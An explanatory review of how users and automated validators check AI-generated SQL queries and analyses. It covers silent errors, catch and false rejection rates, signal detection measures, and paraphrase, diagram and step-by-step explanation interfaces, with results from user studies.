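# Interfaces and explanations that help users verify AI-generated queries and data analyses

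## What must a user check in an AI-generated analysis, and how is success measured?

A text-to-SQL system takes a question in ordinary language and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. Current systems use large language models to write the query, and the same models also write longer analyses in programming languages such as Python. Someone who never learned SQL can now get an average or a ranking from a company database within seconds, but the query is not guaranteed to compute what they had in mind.

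Some wrong queries are easy to notice because they crash. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,602 wrong queries into 27 types of error. The queries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models from before 2025, so the frequencies are out of date, but the error types still illustrate the problem. A query that calls a function the database lacks, such as `DIVIDE(a, b)`, fails with an error message. But in SQLite, the database system used in the study, a query that divides one whole number by another runs normally and drops the decimals. One such query returned 1 instead of 1.416. This is a silent error, a mistake in a query or analysis that runs without any warning and returns a plausible but wrong result. Xu, Lin and Ma observe in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) that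 a query that fails is the safe case for people who do not read SQL, because they can see that something went wrong.

### Tables, joins and averages

A relational database keeps its data in tables, in which each row describes one thing and each column one property. A small shop might have a table of orders:

| Order | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shipped | 120 |
| 2 | cancelled | 60 |
| 3 | shipped | 30 |

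and a table of the items in those orders:

| Order | Item |
|---|---|
| 1 | desk |
| 1 | chair |
| 1 | lamp |
| 2 | shelf |
| 3 | cushion |

A filter keeps only the rows that meet a condition, for example the orders with the status "shipped". Grouping collects the rows that share a value and computes one figure for each group. Grouping the orders by status, for example, gives an average of 75 for the shipped orders and 60 for the single cancelled order. A join matches the rows of two tables on a column they share, here the order number. Order 1 matches three item rows, so the join produces three rows for it, each with the full value of 120.

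Suppose that a manager asks for the average order value and the model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(o.value)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The join produces five rows, with the values 120, 120, 120, 60 and 30. They add up to 450, so the query returns an average of 90. But the shop has only three orders, worth 210 in total, so the correct average is 70. A manager who looks only at the output is unlikely to notice the error, because 90 is plausible for a shop whose orders range from 30 to 120. The join is an understandable mistake, because the query would have needed the items table if the manager had asked about orders that contain furniture.

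The figure of 70 also rests on an assumption, meaning a choice the model made that the question left open. It includes order 2, which the customer cancelled. If cancelled orders should not count, the answer is 75. Both calculations are sound, so the choice between them depends on the manager's purpose, not on skill in SQL. The 90 is wrong either way. The two problems can also occur together. A query that drops the cancelled order but keeps the join returns 97.5.

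Choices about what counts as one observation have changed published findings. Xu and colleagues describe an influential study reporting that high public debt slows economic growth. The study first worked out one average for each country and then took the average of those figures, which gave a single high-debt year in one country the same weight as a long run of such years in another. Correcting the data and weighting every year equally changed average growth in the high-debt countries from −0.1% to 2.2% a year.

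A user checking an analysis has to confirm that the query reads the right tables and columns, that its joins don't drop or duplicate rows, that its filters keep the rows the question is about, and that each count or average uses the right unit (for example, orders rather than order lines). The user also has to find out which choices the model made and whether they suit the purpose, which is difficult because a choice may not be visible in the result.

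### Judging a query without a trusted reference

A teacher can mark a student's query by comparing it with a trusted reference query, but ordinary users of AI-generated queries have no reference. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) calls the task of judging a query without one "reference-free validation". The validator, who may be a person or another model, receives the question, the schema (the list of tables and columns with the rules that hold for them) and the candidate query, and must accept or reject the query. The paper counts a query as correct only if it returns the intended answer on every database that the schema permits, under the validator's intended reading of the question.

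Software can do the same task. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, define a verifier as a function that takes the question, the candidate query and the schema, and returns either a plain verdict or a score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off. In experiments, researchers have a reference that they use to label each query as right or wrong, but they keep it from the validator. *TraceSQL* (2026), which describes an automatic verifier, uses the reference to supply labels for training and evaluation but never includes it in the verifier's input.

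Running a query and looking at the result may not reveal a mistake, because the run tests the query on only one set of data. If each of the three orders had contained a single item, the faulty join would have produced three rows and the query would have returned the correct answer, 70. The error would have stayed hidden until a customer bought two items in one order. Zhang and colleagues give duplicates, missing values and missing joins as errors of this sort.

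Reference queries are not always reliable. *SpotIt* (2025), which uses formal verification to compare queries, lists three reasons why a generated query may disagree with a reference: the question is ambiguous, the reference is wrong, or the generated query is wrong. Only the last is the model's error. Alrashed and colleagues audited three standard benchmarks and traced over two-thirds of the generator's apparent failures to flawed labels. Xu and colleagues found that, on 79 BIRD benchmark questions with two valid readings, accepting either reading raised the accuracy of four current models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5) from 25% to 57%. A study of human validators that uses such a benchmark without checking it will count some sensible verdicts as mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reworded the questions in their user study so that the wording alone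 determined which queries were correct.

### Five designs, and who uses them

Researchers have built several kinds of interface to help users make this judgment, and the shop example illustrates each one. A paraphrase restates the generated query in plain language, and it counts as a faithful explanation only if it is derived from the code and not from the user's question. A step-by-step breakdown explains the query one operation at a time. Decomposition, a stricter form of breakdown, splits the query into blocks, and the validator judges each block against its own sub-question. Intermediate tables show the data after one step, such as the five rows after the join. A provenance link leads from a stated figure, such as 90, to the cells or computation that produced it. Editable assumptions list the model's choices, such as "cancelled orders count", and let the user change them.

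Users bring different knowledge to these displays depending on whether they can read SQL. A data analyst can see the join in the query above and may recognise the danger at once, but may not know whether the shop counts cancelled orders. The manager knows that rule but cannot find the join. If the manager sees only the result, an assumption stays hidden unless the interface displays it. Because the two groups know different things, results from one do not apply to the other. Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 students proficient in SQL, so their findings provide little evidence of how the manager would fare with the same screens.

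### The measures

Two rates are the main measures of how well validators detect errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong queries or analyses that validators reject. The false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that they reject. Machine learning papers often use other terms. Zhang and colleagues report the catch rate as recall, and they report specificity, which is 100% minus the false rejection rate. They also report precision, the share of rejected queries that are wrong.

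Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the term refers to an action, not a feeling of trust. In an experiment where validators accept or reject each analysis, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate, so validators who catch 40% of wrong analyses overrely on the other 60%. A trust questionnaire doesn't measure this, because users may describe themselves as sceptical and still accept a wrong analysis, perhaps for lack of time.

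Repair success is the share of wrong queries that users manage to correct. Users may notice an error without being able to repair it. The manager, for example, may feel sure that 90 is too high without knowing what to change. A wrong repair can also return the right number. Changing `AVG(o.value)` to `AVG(DISTINCT o.value)` makes the original query ignore repeated values, and on the shop's data it then returns 70, the correct average. But if order 3 were worth 60, the same as order 2, the patched query would drop one of them and return 90 instead of 80. An experiment should therefore score the repaired query itself, or test it on several databases, rather than check one number. It should also count the correct queries that a repair breaks. Shen and colleagues found that automatic repair methods for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o queries fixed 75 to 161 of 690 wrong queries and introduced 4 to 55 new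 errors.

Verification time needs to be reported separately for correct and incorrect items, because a user can stop reading a query after finding a mistake but has to read all of it to confirm that it is correct. An interface that makes people faster may have made checking easier or may have led them to skip it. Researchers can distinguish the two only by looking at whether people's verdicts were correct.

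Confidence is how sure users say they are of their own judgment, usually as a percentage or on a scale. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the chance that the output is right. When a well-calibrated user rates analyses as 80% likely to be right, about 80% of them are. If users are 95% sure of a set of results but only 80% are correct, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar measure for behaviour, which uses controlled studies with planted errors to plot a curve of how often people rely on an output against how often it is correct.

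A user can be well calibrated without being able to find mistakes. A user who knows that one analysis in five is wrong, and gives every analysis an 80% chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated on average but has not identified a single error. The Brier score, a common way to score such estimates, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. This user scores 0.16, while someone who correctly judged every analysis with complete certainty would score 0.

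### When a higher catch rate is only more suspicion

Suppose that 20 of 100 analyses are wrong. With interface A, users reject 8 of the wrong analyses and 4 of the 80 right ones. With interface B, they reject 16 wrong ones and 24 right ones. Interface B doubles the catch rate from 40% to 80%, but it also raises the false rejection rate from 5% to 30%. A study that reported only the catch rate would show the improvement and omit the increase in false rejections.

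Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates two explanations for such a change. Applied here, it assumes that every analysis raises some doubt in the user, and that wrong analyses raise more on average, though the two ranges overlap. The user rejects an analysis when the doubt passes a certain level, which is marked by the criterion, written c. Sensitivity, written d′, describes how far apart right and wrong analyses lie for this user. In the basic model, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets it out, doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both right and wrong analyses, and d′ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the user cannot tell right analyses from wrong ones.

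Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas. With H for the hit rate (here the catch rate) and F for the false alarm rate (here the false rejection rate), they are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, negative for smaller proportions and positive for larger ones. For interface A, d′ is z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.253 + 1.645 = 1.392. For interface B it is z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366.

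| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses rejected, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Right analyses rejected, of 80 | 4 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 84 | 72 |

Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.4 for both interfaces. Interface B made users more suspicious but no better at telling wrong analyses from right ones, and a stern warning at the top of interface A might have had the same effect. If users of interface B had rejected 16 wrong analyses and only 4 right ones, d′ would have risen to about 2.5, which would be evidence of better detection.

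Suspicion can still be worthwhile. Compared with A, interface B prevents 8 missed errors but causes 20 extra false rejections, so it is the better choice when a missed error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. That seems likely for a figure in a company's annual accounts, but less likely for a rough look at last week's sales. The right level of suspicion also depends on how good the model is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how people combine their judgment with a machine's, finds that a neutral attitude to advice is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that a greater readiness to accept advice is best when the AI is more accurate.

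The number of correct verdicts, which many studies report as accuracy, depends on the mix of correct and incorrect analyses. In the example, A produces 84 correct verdicts and B produces 72. If 80 of the 100 analyses were wrong and users kept the same two rates, A would produce 51 and B would produce 78. Accuracy figures from studies with different mixes therefore cannot be compared directly. A mix with this many wrong analyses is plausible. On 305 hard questions, mostly about an enterprise database, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write one query each using an older prompting method, and 243 of the queries failed the benchmarks' own tests. The questions were difficult by design, so this result does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

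AI assistance can change how much evidence people require before they give an answer, even when their accuracy doesn't measurably change. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with simulated assistance that GPT-4, a model from before 2025, had generated in advance at 70% accuracy. In all three versions of the interface that included the AI's recommendation, people required less evidence to declare a theme present than a control group without AI. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, a measure of how well people distinguish present themes from absent ones, differed significantly between the groups, though with 20 puzzles per person the study could have missed a modest difference in d′. An accuracy score alone would not have revealed the clear change in how much evidence people required.

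The same thing happens to machine validators. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They varied how much detail each recommendation gave about its own checks. The models caught nearly all the planted errors at every level of detail (99.3% with no account of the checks and 100% with the most detailed one). But as the accounts became more detailed, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while it barely changed in the two Claude models.

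The sign of c depends on what a study counts as a hit. Chen and colleagues count the rejection of a wrong output as a hit, as in the example above, so a negative c means that users lean toward rejecting outputs. In *Beyond AI advice*, a negative c means that they lean toward accepting them. The formula also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to the number of rejections and one case to the total before computing each rate. This can change the result considerably in a small study.

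### What a study must contain

To show that an interface improves error detection, a study has to mix correct and incorrect items without telling participants which are which. A participant who rejects everything would score 100% if every item were wrong, and there would be no errors to detect if every item were right. The wrong items should also be plausible. Alrashed and colleagues point out that random errors are too easy to reject, and they collect a strong generator's actual mistakes for their tests.

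The study also needs a baseline in which people judge the same items without the support. SQL readers would see only the question, the schema and the query, and other users would see only the question and the result. Comparing people before and after they receive the new interface is not enough, because practice alone improves performance. In Benk and Miller's experiment, d′ rose between the training and test phases in every group, including the group without AI. Researchers can control for practice by randomly assigning participants to an interface, or by having everyone use both and reversing the order for half of them.

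Finally, the study must record each participant's verdict on each item separately from any repair or rating. When researchers report only how many participants ended up with a correct query, readers cannot tell whether people noticed the mistake or the tool happened to produce a better query on the next attempt. Ratings of ease or confidence measure how people experienced an interface, so they cannot replace the verdicts. Recording the reason for each rejection also helps, because a person may reject a wrong query over a part that is correct.

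The user study by Zhang and colleagues meets these conditions. Each participant judged one whole query and one decomposed query, some of them correct and some not, and the researchers recorded verdicts, explanations and times. Participants rejected wrong candidates in 4 of 11 judgments with whole queries (36%) and in 10 of 11 with decomposed ones (91%), and they accepted the correct candidates in all six judgments in each condition. With the log-linear correction, these counts give a d′ of about 1.1 for whole queries and 2.6 for decomposed ones, so the gain seems to reflect better discernment rather than a greater tendency to reject queries. However, the study had few judgments of correct queries. Even if the six in each condition are treated as independent, six acceptances out of six are compatible with a true false rejection rate as high as 39%.

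## Does restating SQL in plain language or as a diagram reveal its mistakes?

A manager who cannot read SQL might still recognise a wrong query if it were translated into ordinary language. Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009), in *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, proposed that after a database system turns a user's question into SQL, it should translate the SQL back into ordinary language for the user to check. This paraphrase can reveal a mistake only if its wording differs from the question where the query does, which depends on how the system writes it.

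### Paraphrases from templates

The older method uses templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for the names of tables, columns and values. Koutrika, Simitsis and Ioannidis (2010), in *Explaining Structured Queries in Natural Language*, first turn the query into a graph, with tables, columns and values as points and joins and conditions as the lines between them. Each line is labelled with a phrase. In their example of a university database, "are taught by" links courses to instructors and "have taken" links students to courses. Their program chooses one table as the subject of the sentence, follows the lines outward from it and strings together the phrases along the way.

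The program has to choose what the description is about because SQL does not specify it. A request for students and the courses they took produces the same query as a request for courses and the students who took them. Koutrika and colleagues choose a table that contributes columns to the result and is near the middle of the graph, which keeps references to the other tables short.

Their simplest method then describes the columns to return, the joins and the conditions, in that order. For a query that joins seven tables, its paraphrase is 66 words long and ends with four conditions in a row. Another method puts each condition next to the thing it restricts, as in "students whose class is 2011 and that have taken these courses", and its paraphrase is 70 words long. Both follow the code closely, but a manager would need patience to check either one against the question the query was meant to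 answer.

A designer can shorten the text by writing a template for a whole chain of joins. In one example, the phrase "have been in classes of" replaces the path from students through their course records, the courses and the timetable to the instructors. The phrase is easy to read but doesn't quite match the example query, because the query links students to instructors by course number alone, even though the course records and the timetable also give the year. A student who took a course in 2009 could therefore appear alongside someone who taught it only in 2010.

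The longer versions can mislead too. The same query links comments to students by student number but not by course, so if a student took two of the listed courses and commented on one, the comment appears beside both. The paraphrase accurately describes the comments as "given by these students", but a reader who wanted comments about the listed courses could easily assume the query returns those.

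Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, wrote explanation templates for the 57 most frequent query shapes in Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. These shapes cover 85% of its queries. The templates are written as if every join keeps only matching rows. This is true throughout Spider, but other databases often need joins that also keep unmatched rows, and the templates would misdescribe those joins.

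Elgohary and colleagues save words by replacing a sort followed by `LIMIT 1`, which keeps only the top row, with "find largest" or "find smallest". The shorter wording omits that the query returns only one row even when several tie for first, which can be a mistake. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' user study found this kind of mistake in the SQL, but they could not have found it in a paraphrase that said only "the largest".

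### When one sentence fits two queries

A paraphrase can be accurate and still hide the error, as the shop's faulty average shows. "The average order value" describes both the correct query, which averages three orders and returns 70, and the wrong one, which averages five rows and returns 90. A template might produce "the average value of orders that contain items", which mentions the join but sounds like a filter. Since every order contains at least one item, the manager would expect such a filter to leave the average unchanged.

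The paraphrase "the average of order value over every order-item row" exposes the error, because it names the rows the query averages over. The manager still has to work out that order 1 has three such rows. A paraphrase for people who don't read SQL should probably spell this out, for example by adding that each order counts once for every item in it.

The same ambiguity occurs in real benchmark queries. Alrashed and colleagues discuss a question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia. The benchmark's reference query counts the entries in the city column, while the generated query counts the distinct cities, and "the number of cities" describes both. The two queries return the same number for Orange County, but Loudoun County has 36 rows and only 16 distinct cities, so the reference query would return more than twice the correct number there. Whole-number division is equally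 hard to notice in a plain-language description, because "sales divided by customers" fits a query that keeps the decimals as well as one that drops them.

A paraphrase built from a query's clauses also doesn't show that a condition is missing. If the manager asked about orders in 2025 and the query has no date filter, a careful reader can notice that the paraphrase lacks the year. But the manager's question about average order value didn't mention cancelled orders, and neither does the paraphrase, so comparing the two won't reveal that the query includes them.

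Paraphrases should work better for mistakes that put a wrong name in the sentence, such as the wrong table or column. Elgohary and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They recruited ten crowd workers who knew no SQL and showed them a question, an overview of the tables with two sample rows each, and a template-based explanation of a generated query. The workers decided whether the query answered the question and, if not, described how to correct it.

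The workers judged 5,409 queries. They accepted 96.4% of the 427 correct ones. The other 4,982 did not match the benchmark's reference, and the workers accepted 279 of them. A manual check found that 95.5% of those acceptances were right, because the query was equivalent to the reference but written differently. The workers therefore accepted about 13 wrong queries. If the queries they rejected from this group really were wrong, they caught more than 99% of the wrong ones.

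This is much higher than the 36% that Zhang and colleagues measured among SQL-proficient students who read whole queries, but the two results are not comparable. Elgohary and colleagues took their queries from Seq2Struct, a 2019 system that answered only about four in ten benchmark questions correctly and often made crude mistakes. Asked for the names of races held between 2009 and 2011, it wrote a query for the countries of circuits with a latitude between 2009 and 2011. Almost any faithful paraphrase would expose this mistake. About two-thirds of the edits needed to correct the system's queries involved a single word or symbol, and 89% of those concerned a table or column name.

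Other features of the study also favoured a high catch rate. About 87% of the queries were wrong, so the workers had good reason to expect errors. The researchers reviewed samples of the answers, excluded workers who gave inaccurate ones, and had all of those workers' annotations redone. The study's main limitation is that nobody judged the same queries from the raw SQL or the results alone, so it cannot show how much the paraphrase contributed.

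### Paraphrases from language models

A language model can paraphrase kinds of queries that no template covers, and it can use shorter and more natural wording. One example query for *λόγος* (Logos), a system that translates queries into narratives, selects actors for whom the number of different film years equals one. "Actors whose films all came out in the same year" is more natural and just as accurate. A template system can produce that wording only if a designer has anticipated the pattern, whereas a language model can often recognise it.

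The drawback is that a model's paraphrase is not guaranteed to match the code. A designer can check in advance which details a template drops, but a model may mention the join to the items table in one paraphrase and omit it from the next. A reader who sees only the shorter version cannot tell that anything is missing.

The risk grows when the prompt also includes the user's question. Suppose the model receives the manager's request for the average order value along with the faulty query. Because `AVG(o.value)` seems to fit the request, the model may reply that the query calculates the average order value. This repeats the manager's intent instead of describing the code, so comparing it with the original question won't reveal the mistake.

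Alrashed and colleagues guard against this by withholding the question from the model that translates the SQL back into words. They argue, but have not measured, that a translator working only from the query and the schema is unlikely to undo the error by chance. The protection is incomplete because the query's own text can reveal the intent. If the model that wrote the faulty query had labelled the output column `average_order_value`, a translator could repeat the manager's words without seeing the question. Removing such labels and any comments before the translation would prevent this.

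### Translating the query back and comparing

Alrashed and colleagues use this blind translation in an automatic check they call round-trip critique. One model call turns the SQL into a question, and another scores how closely that question matches the original, from 1 (no alignment) to 5 (perfect equivalence). The check rejects the query if the score is below 4. With Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), it caught 34% of the wrong queries from three benchmarks and rejected 16% of the correct ones. When the same model judged the SQL directly, it caught 22% of the wrong queries and rejected 6% of the correct ones.

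Zhang and colleagues later ran the check with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, on the 305 hard questions for which GPT-6 Luna had written queries. It caught only 43 of the 243 wrong queries. Of the 200 it missed, 89 received a score of 5, so the judge treated the restated question as equivalent to the original even though the query returned the wrong result. The same model caught 61 wrong queries when it read the SQL itself. Converting the rates to d′, the measure of how well a judge separates right queries from wrong ones, gives the following comparison:

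| Judge | What it compared with the question | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the SQL | 22.5% | 6.2% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the restated question | 34.2% | 15.8% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | the SQL | 25.1% | 9.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | the restated question | 17.7% | 4.8% | 0.73 |

With the restated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect queries, and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected fewer of both. Restating did not clearly improve either model's ability to tell correct queries from incorrect ones. The small differences in d′ deserve little weight, because only 62 of the 305 queries were correct and the benchmark labels behind the Gemini figures include many errors. The round trip also took longer in the tests by Alrashed and colleagues, averaging 41 seconds per query against 8 seconds for the direct judgment.

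When an error was missed, the translator may have left the faulty detail out of the restated question, or the judge may have overlooked it there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low catch rate to the judge's step, because comparing two questions in ordinary language misses many differences that change the result.

Alrashed and colleagues examined ten wrong queries that had passed both the round trip and a separate check with invented data. The main problems were missing requested columns and filters that were too loose, for example because the query used "or" instead of "and". This mistake changes only one short word in a paraphrase, but it can add thousands of rows to the result.

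Both studies used a model as the judge, so their figures do not show how many errors a manager would catch by reading the same paraphrases. A manager might recognise a wrong business term that the model accepts, but might also skim the text and miss a changed condition.

### Drawing the query instead

When Leventidis and colleagues presented QueryVis in 2020, they argued that paraphrases of complex queries can become too long to be useful, according to *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024). QueryVis draws each table as a box listing the relevant columns and each join as a line between boxes. It is most useful for nested queries, in which one query contains another. For example, a query for customers who have never bought a lamp may contain an inner query for lamp purchases. The diagram frames the inner query to show that the condition is "no such purchase exists".

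Relational Diagrams (Gatterbauer and Dunne, 2024) also use frames to show negation in nested queries. SQLVis (Miedema and Fletcher, 2021) draws queries as graphs for people learning SQL.

These diagrams represent the code, so the wording of the user's question cannot affect them as it can a model's paraphrase. They also make the structure of a query easy to see. A diagram of the faulty shop query would show a box for orders, a box for items and a line joining their order numbers. A data analyst might ask why an average of orders needs the items table. But the diagram would not show that order 1 appears three times after the join, so the manager would learn little more from it than from the phrase "orders that contain items".

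The QueryVis experiment tested how quickly people understand a query, and found that logic-based diagrams, in the words of the paper's title, "help Users Understand Complicated SQL Queries Faster". Faster understanding helps a programmer who has inherited someone else's code, but someone checking a query must also compare it with the question. They might understand that a query averages order-item rows and still accept it because they have forgotten that the question was about orders, or reject it without understanding it because a result of 90 looks too high. A test of reading speed therefore cannot show whether diagrams help people reject wrong queries.

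Tian and colleagues chose text for their system partly because an earlier comparison that included SQLVis had suggested that graphs can be too complex and counter-intuitive for non-experts. But when they tried a predecessor of the system with three people, the participants struggled to understand joins from natural-language descriptions alone.

### Asking a chat model to explain

People using a chat model can ask for whatever explanation they want. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed 16 people trying to repair complex queries that contained errors. Half of them had less than a year of SQL experience. Each participant had up to four tasks. They could use ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and a search engine in three of the tasks, and only the search engine in the other.

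Participants asked for help with understanding more often than for a solution. In 41% of 136 prompts, they asked for an explanation or similar support. In a third, they asked for help with a limited step such as checking an idea, and in 26% they asked the model to find or fix the error. One participant asked what a query did and told the model not to change it.

Many of these explanations came from a model that had not been given the task. In 33 of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, participants included neither the task description nor the schema. Some of these omissions may have been accidental, especially among beginners. But one participant with more than six years of SQL experience deliberately left out the task description because it might "influence how it interprets the query". Alrashed and colleagues built the same precaution into round-trip critique. Withholding the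 schema is riskier, because without information about what one row of a table represents, a model may be unable to detect that a join repeats orders.

Participants supplemented the explanations with their own checks. Twelve of the 16 matched parts of the task description to parts of the SQL, and 13 reasoned through concrete examples of what the query would return. These checks can catch errors that a vague paraphrase hides. For example, working through an order with three items quickly exposes the faulty average.

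Even so, access to explanations did not guarantee correct repairs or understanding. Participants with ChatGPT completed 32 of 43 tasks, but 9 of those 32 queries were wrong, as were 10 of their 24 answers to comprehension questions. Comparison with the search-only condition can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because that condition also removed the model's suggested repairs and included only one task per person.

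The study is also weak evidence about silent errors in everyday use, because participants knew from the start that each query was faulty. The same limitation applies to GPT-5.4, whose repairs returned the right rows in 90% to 100% of runs when Sullivan and colleagues asked it to debug these queries by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to decide whether each of the 305 queries was wrong, rejected only a quarter of the wrong ones when it read the SQL directly. The two sets of queries differ in difficulty, but a request to find the bug also reveals that the query is wrong, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

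## Do step-by-step explanations help users find and fix wrong queries?

A single sentence that describes a whole query soon becomes long or vague. Step-by-step explanations give each operation its own short sentence, usually in the order the database runs them. Researchers built three systems of this kind between 2021 and 2024. In one experiment, the steps did not measurably change how often people repaired wrong queries. In two others, people who used newer versions with editable steps completed far more tasks correctly. Differences in the repair tools and baselines probably explain much of the difference in results.

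### From fixed steps to editable ones

*DIY* (2021) presents Debug-It-Yourself, a tool that Narechania, Fourney and colleagues designed for people without expertise in query languages. The tool splits a query into a series of growing subqueries. The first may fetch only the rows of a table, the next may add a filter, and the last is the complete query. Users see each subquery's result on a small sample of the database and a sentence explaining the step. Because the sample is small, they can work out the right answer by hand and compare it with the tool's. The tool also shows which table or column it matched to each word of the question, and users can replace a wrong match from a drop-down menu.

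Narechania and colleagues explored the design with 12 users but reported no objective measures such as completion rates or times, as Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*. The 12-user study therefore cannot show whether the tool helped people catch more errors.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues built STEPS, a system that explains a query in sentences that users can edit. STEPS first separates the query into clauses, such as the source tables, the filter and the output columns. It then translates each clause using fixed rules. `SELECT` becomes "Return", `WHERE` becomes "Keep the records where" and `AVG` becomes "the average value of". The rules don't use the user's question, so the explanation is faithful to the query. Finally, STEPS puts the sentences in the order in which the database executes the clauses, so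 the "Return" sentence comes after the filter even though SQL names the output columns first.

A user who finds a wrong step can rewrite its sentence, delete the step or add another, and STEPS turns the edit back into SQL. For simple edits, such as a different column name or value, STEPS makes the same change directly in the query. For other edits, a neural network writes a new clause from the edited sentence. In tests, the new clause exactly matched the reference 90.6% of the time. STEPS then fits the clause into the query and leaves most of the rest unchanged, so correcting one step is less likely to break other parts of the query.

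SQLucid (2024) builds on STEPS and links the sentences in each step to the data. Hovering over a table or column name in a step opens that table and highlights the column. Clicking a step's number shows the rows after that step. SQLucid computes these rows on the full database because, according to Tian and colleagues, DIY's sample had confused users when its results differed from the real ones.

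### The average order value in steps

Under the STEPS rules, the shop's faulty query becomes roughly this:

1. In table orders and table items
2. Return the average value of the order value

The breakdown puts the join on its own line in step 1. The manager asked only about orders, so an attentive reader might question why that step mentions items. But "and table" doesn't show that the database matches the tables on the order number, or that order 1 now appears three times. SQLucid's wording for such a step, "Merge data in table orders and table items", is no clearer. Step 2 uses the same vague phrase that hides the error in a one-sentence paraphrase, and neither step explains how the join affects the average.

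SQLucid's highlights could even be misleading here. Hovering over "order value" highlights the value column of the orders table, which contains 120, 60 and 30, but the query averages the five values in the joined rows. A manager who averages the highlighted numbers will get 70 and realise that 90 is wrong, but nobody will do this for a table of 10,000 orders. With a table that size, the highlight only confirms that the query uses the right column. Clicking on step 1 is more useful because it shows the joined rows with the repeated order.

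Once the manager understands the problem, they can easily fix it. Deleting "and table items" from step 1 should produce a query that reads only the orders table and returns 70. If cancelled orders should not count, the manager can add the step "Keep the records where status is not cancelled", which changes the answer to 75. DIY's menus allow neither change, because they only let users replace one name with another.

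Editing a step can also introduce the error. When an edited sentence refers to a table that the query doesn't use yet, STEPS automatically joins that table. Suppose the manager starts from a correct query on the orders table and adds "Keep the records where item is desk, chair or cushion". The join would produce two rows for order 1 and one for order 3, so the average would be 90 instead of 75. Step 1 would now mention the items table, but a manager who has just asked about items would have no reason to object.

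Step-by-step explanations expose a wrong filter value better than a missing filter. Tian and colleagues give the example of a question about the first quarter of 2022, for which the model writes a query limited to January. The step "Keep the records where month is January" contradicts the question. The query also ignores the year, which is harder to notice because no step mentions it.

A step-by-step explanation can sound correct even when the query's filter is wrong. SQLucid's first author used the system on 100 benchmark tasks and solved 89. Five of the failures came from misunderstandings. In one, the task concerned French citizens, and the final query filtered for the citizenship "French", but the database stored it as "France". The explanation "Keep the records where citizenship is French" matched the question, so even someone who had helped design the display could not see the error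 from it.

### Repairing queries known to be wrong

In *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (2023), Ning, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of repairing wrong queries. They recruited 9 SQL novices, 10 intermediate users and 7 experienced users at a university. Each of the 26 participants used all four interfaces and had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible. Software chose the queries and assigned the interfaces at random. Participants completed an average of 22 queries, or 5.5 with each interface.

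In the baseline condition, participants looked at the query's result and edited the SQL by hand. The second interface was DIY, with its steps and menus, which the researchers rebuilt because the original code was not public. The third displayed SQLVis diagrams, and the fourth was a chatbot based on MISP, a system that asks users to clarify doubtful parts of the query. The wrong queries came from SmBoP, BRIDGE and GAZP, three older systems trained specifically to write SQL. The study left out the benchmark's hardest questions.

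| Interface | Queries repaired correctly | Average time per correct repair | Ranked most useful | Ranked least useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing SQL by hand | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 people | 6 people |
| DIY-style steps | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 people | 0 people |
| SQLVis diagrams | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 people | 4 people |
| MISP chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 person | 16 people |

Neither accuracy (p = 0.82) nor overall time (p = 0.52) differed to a statistically significant degree. On easy queries, participants were fastest by hand, taking 32 seconds compared with 56 seconds with the steps (p = 0.04 across the four interfaces).

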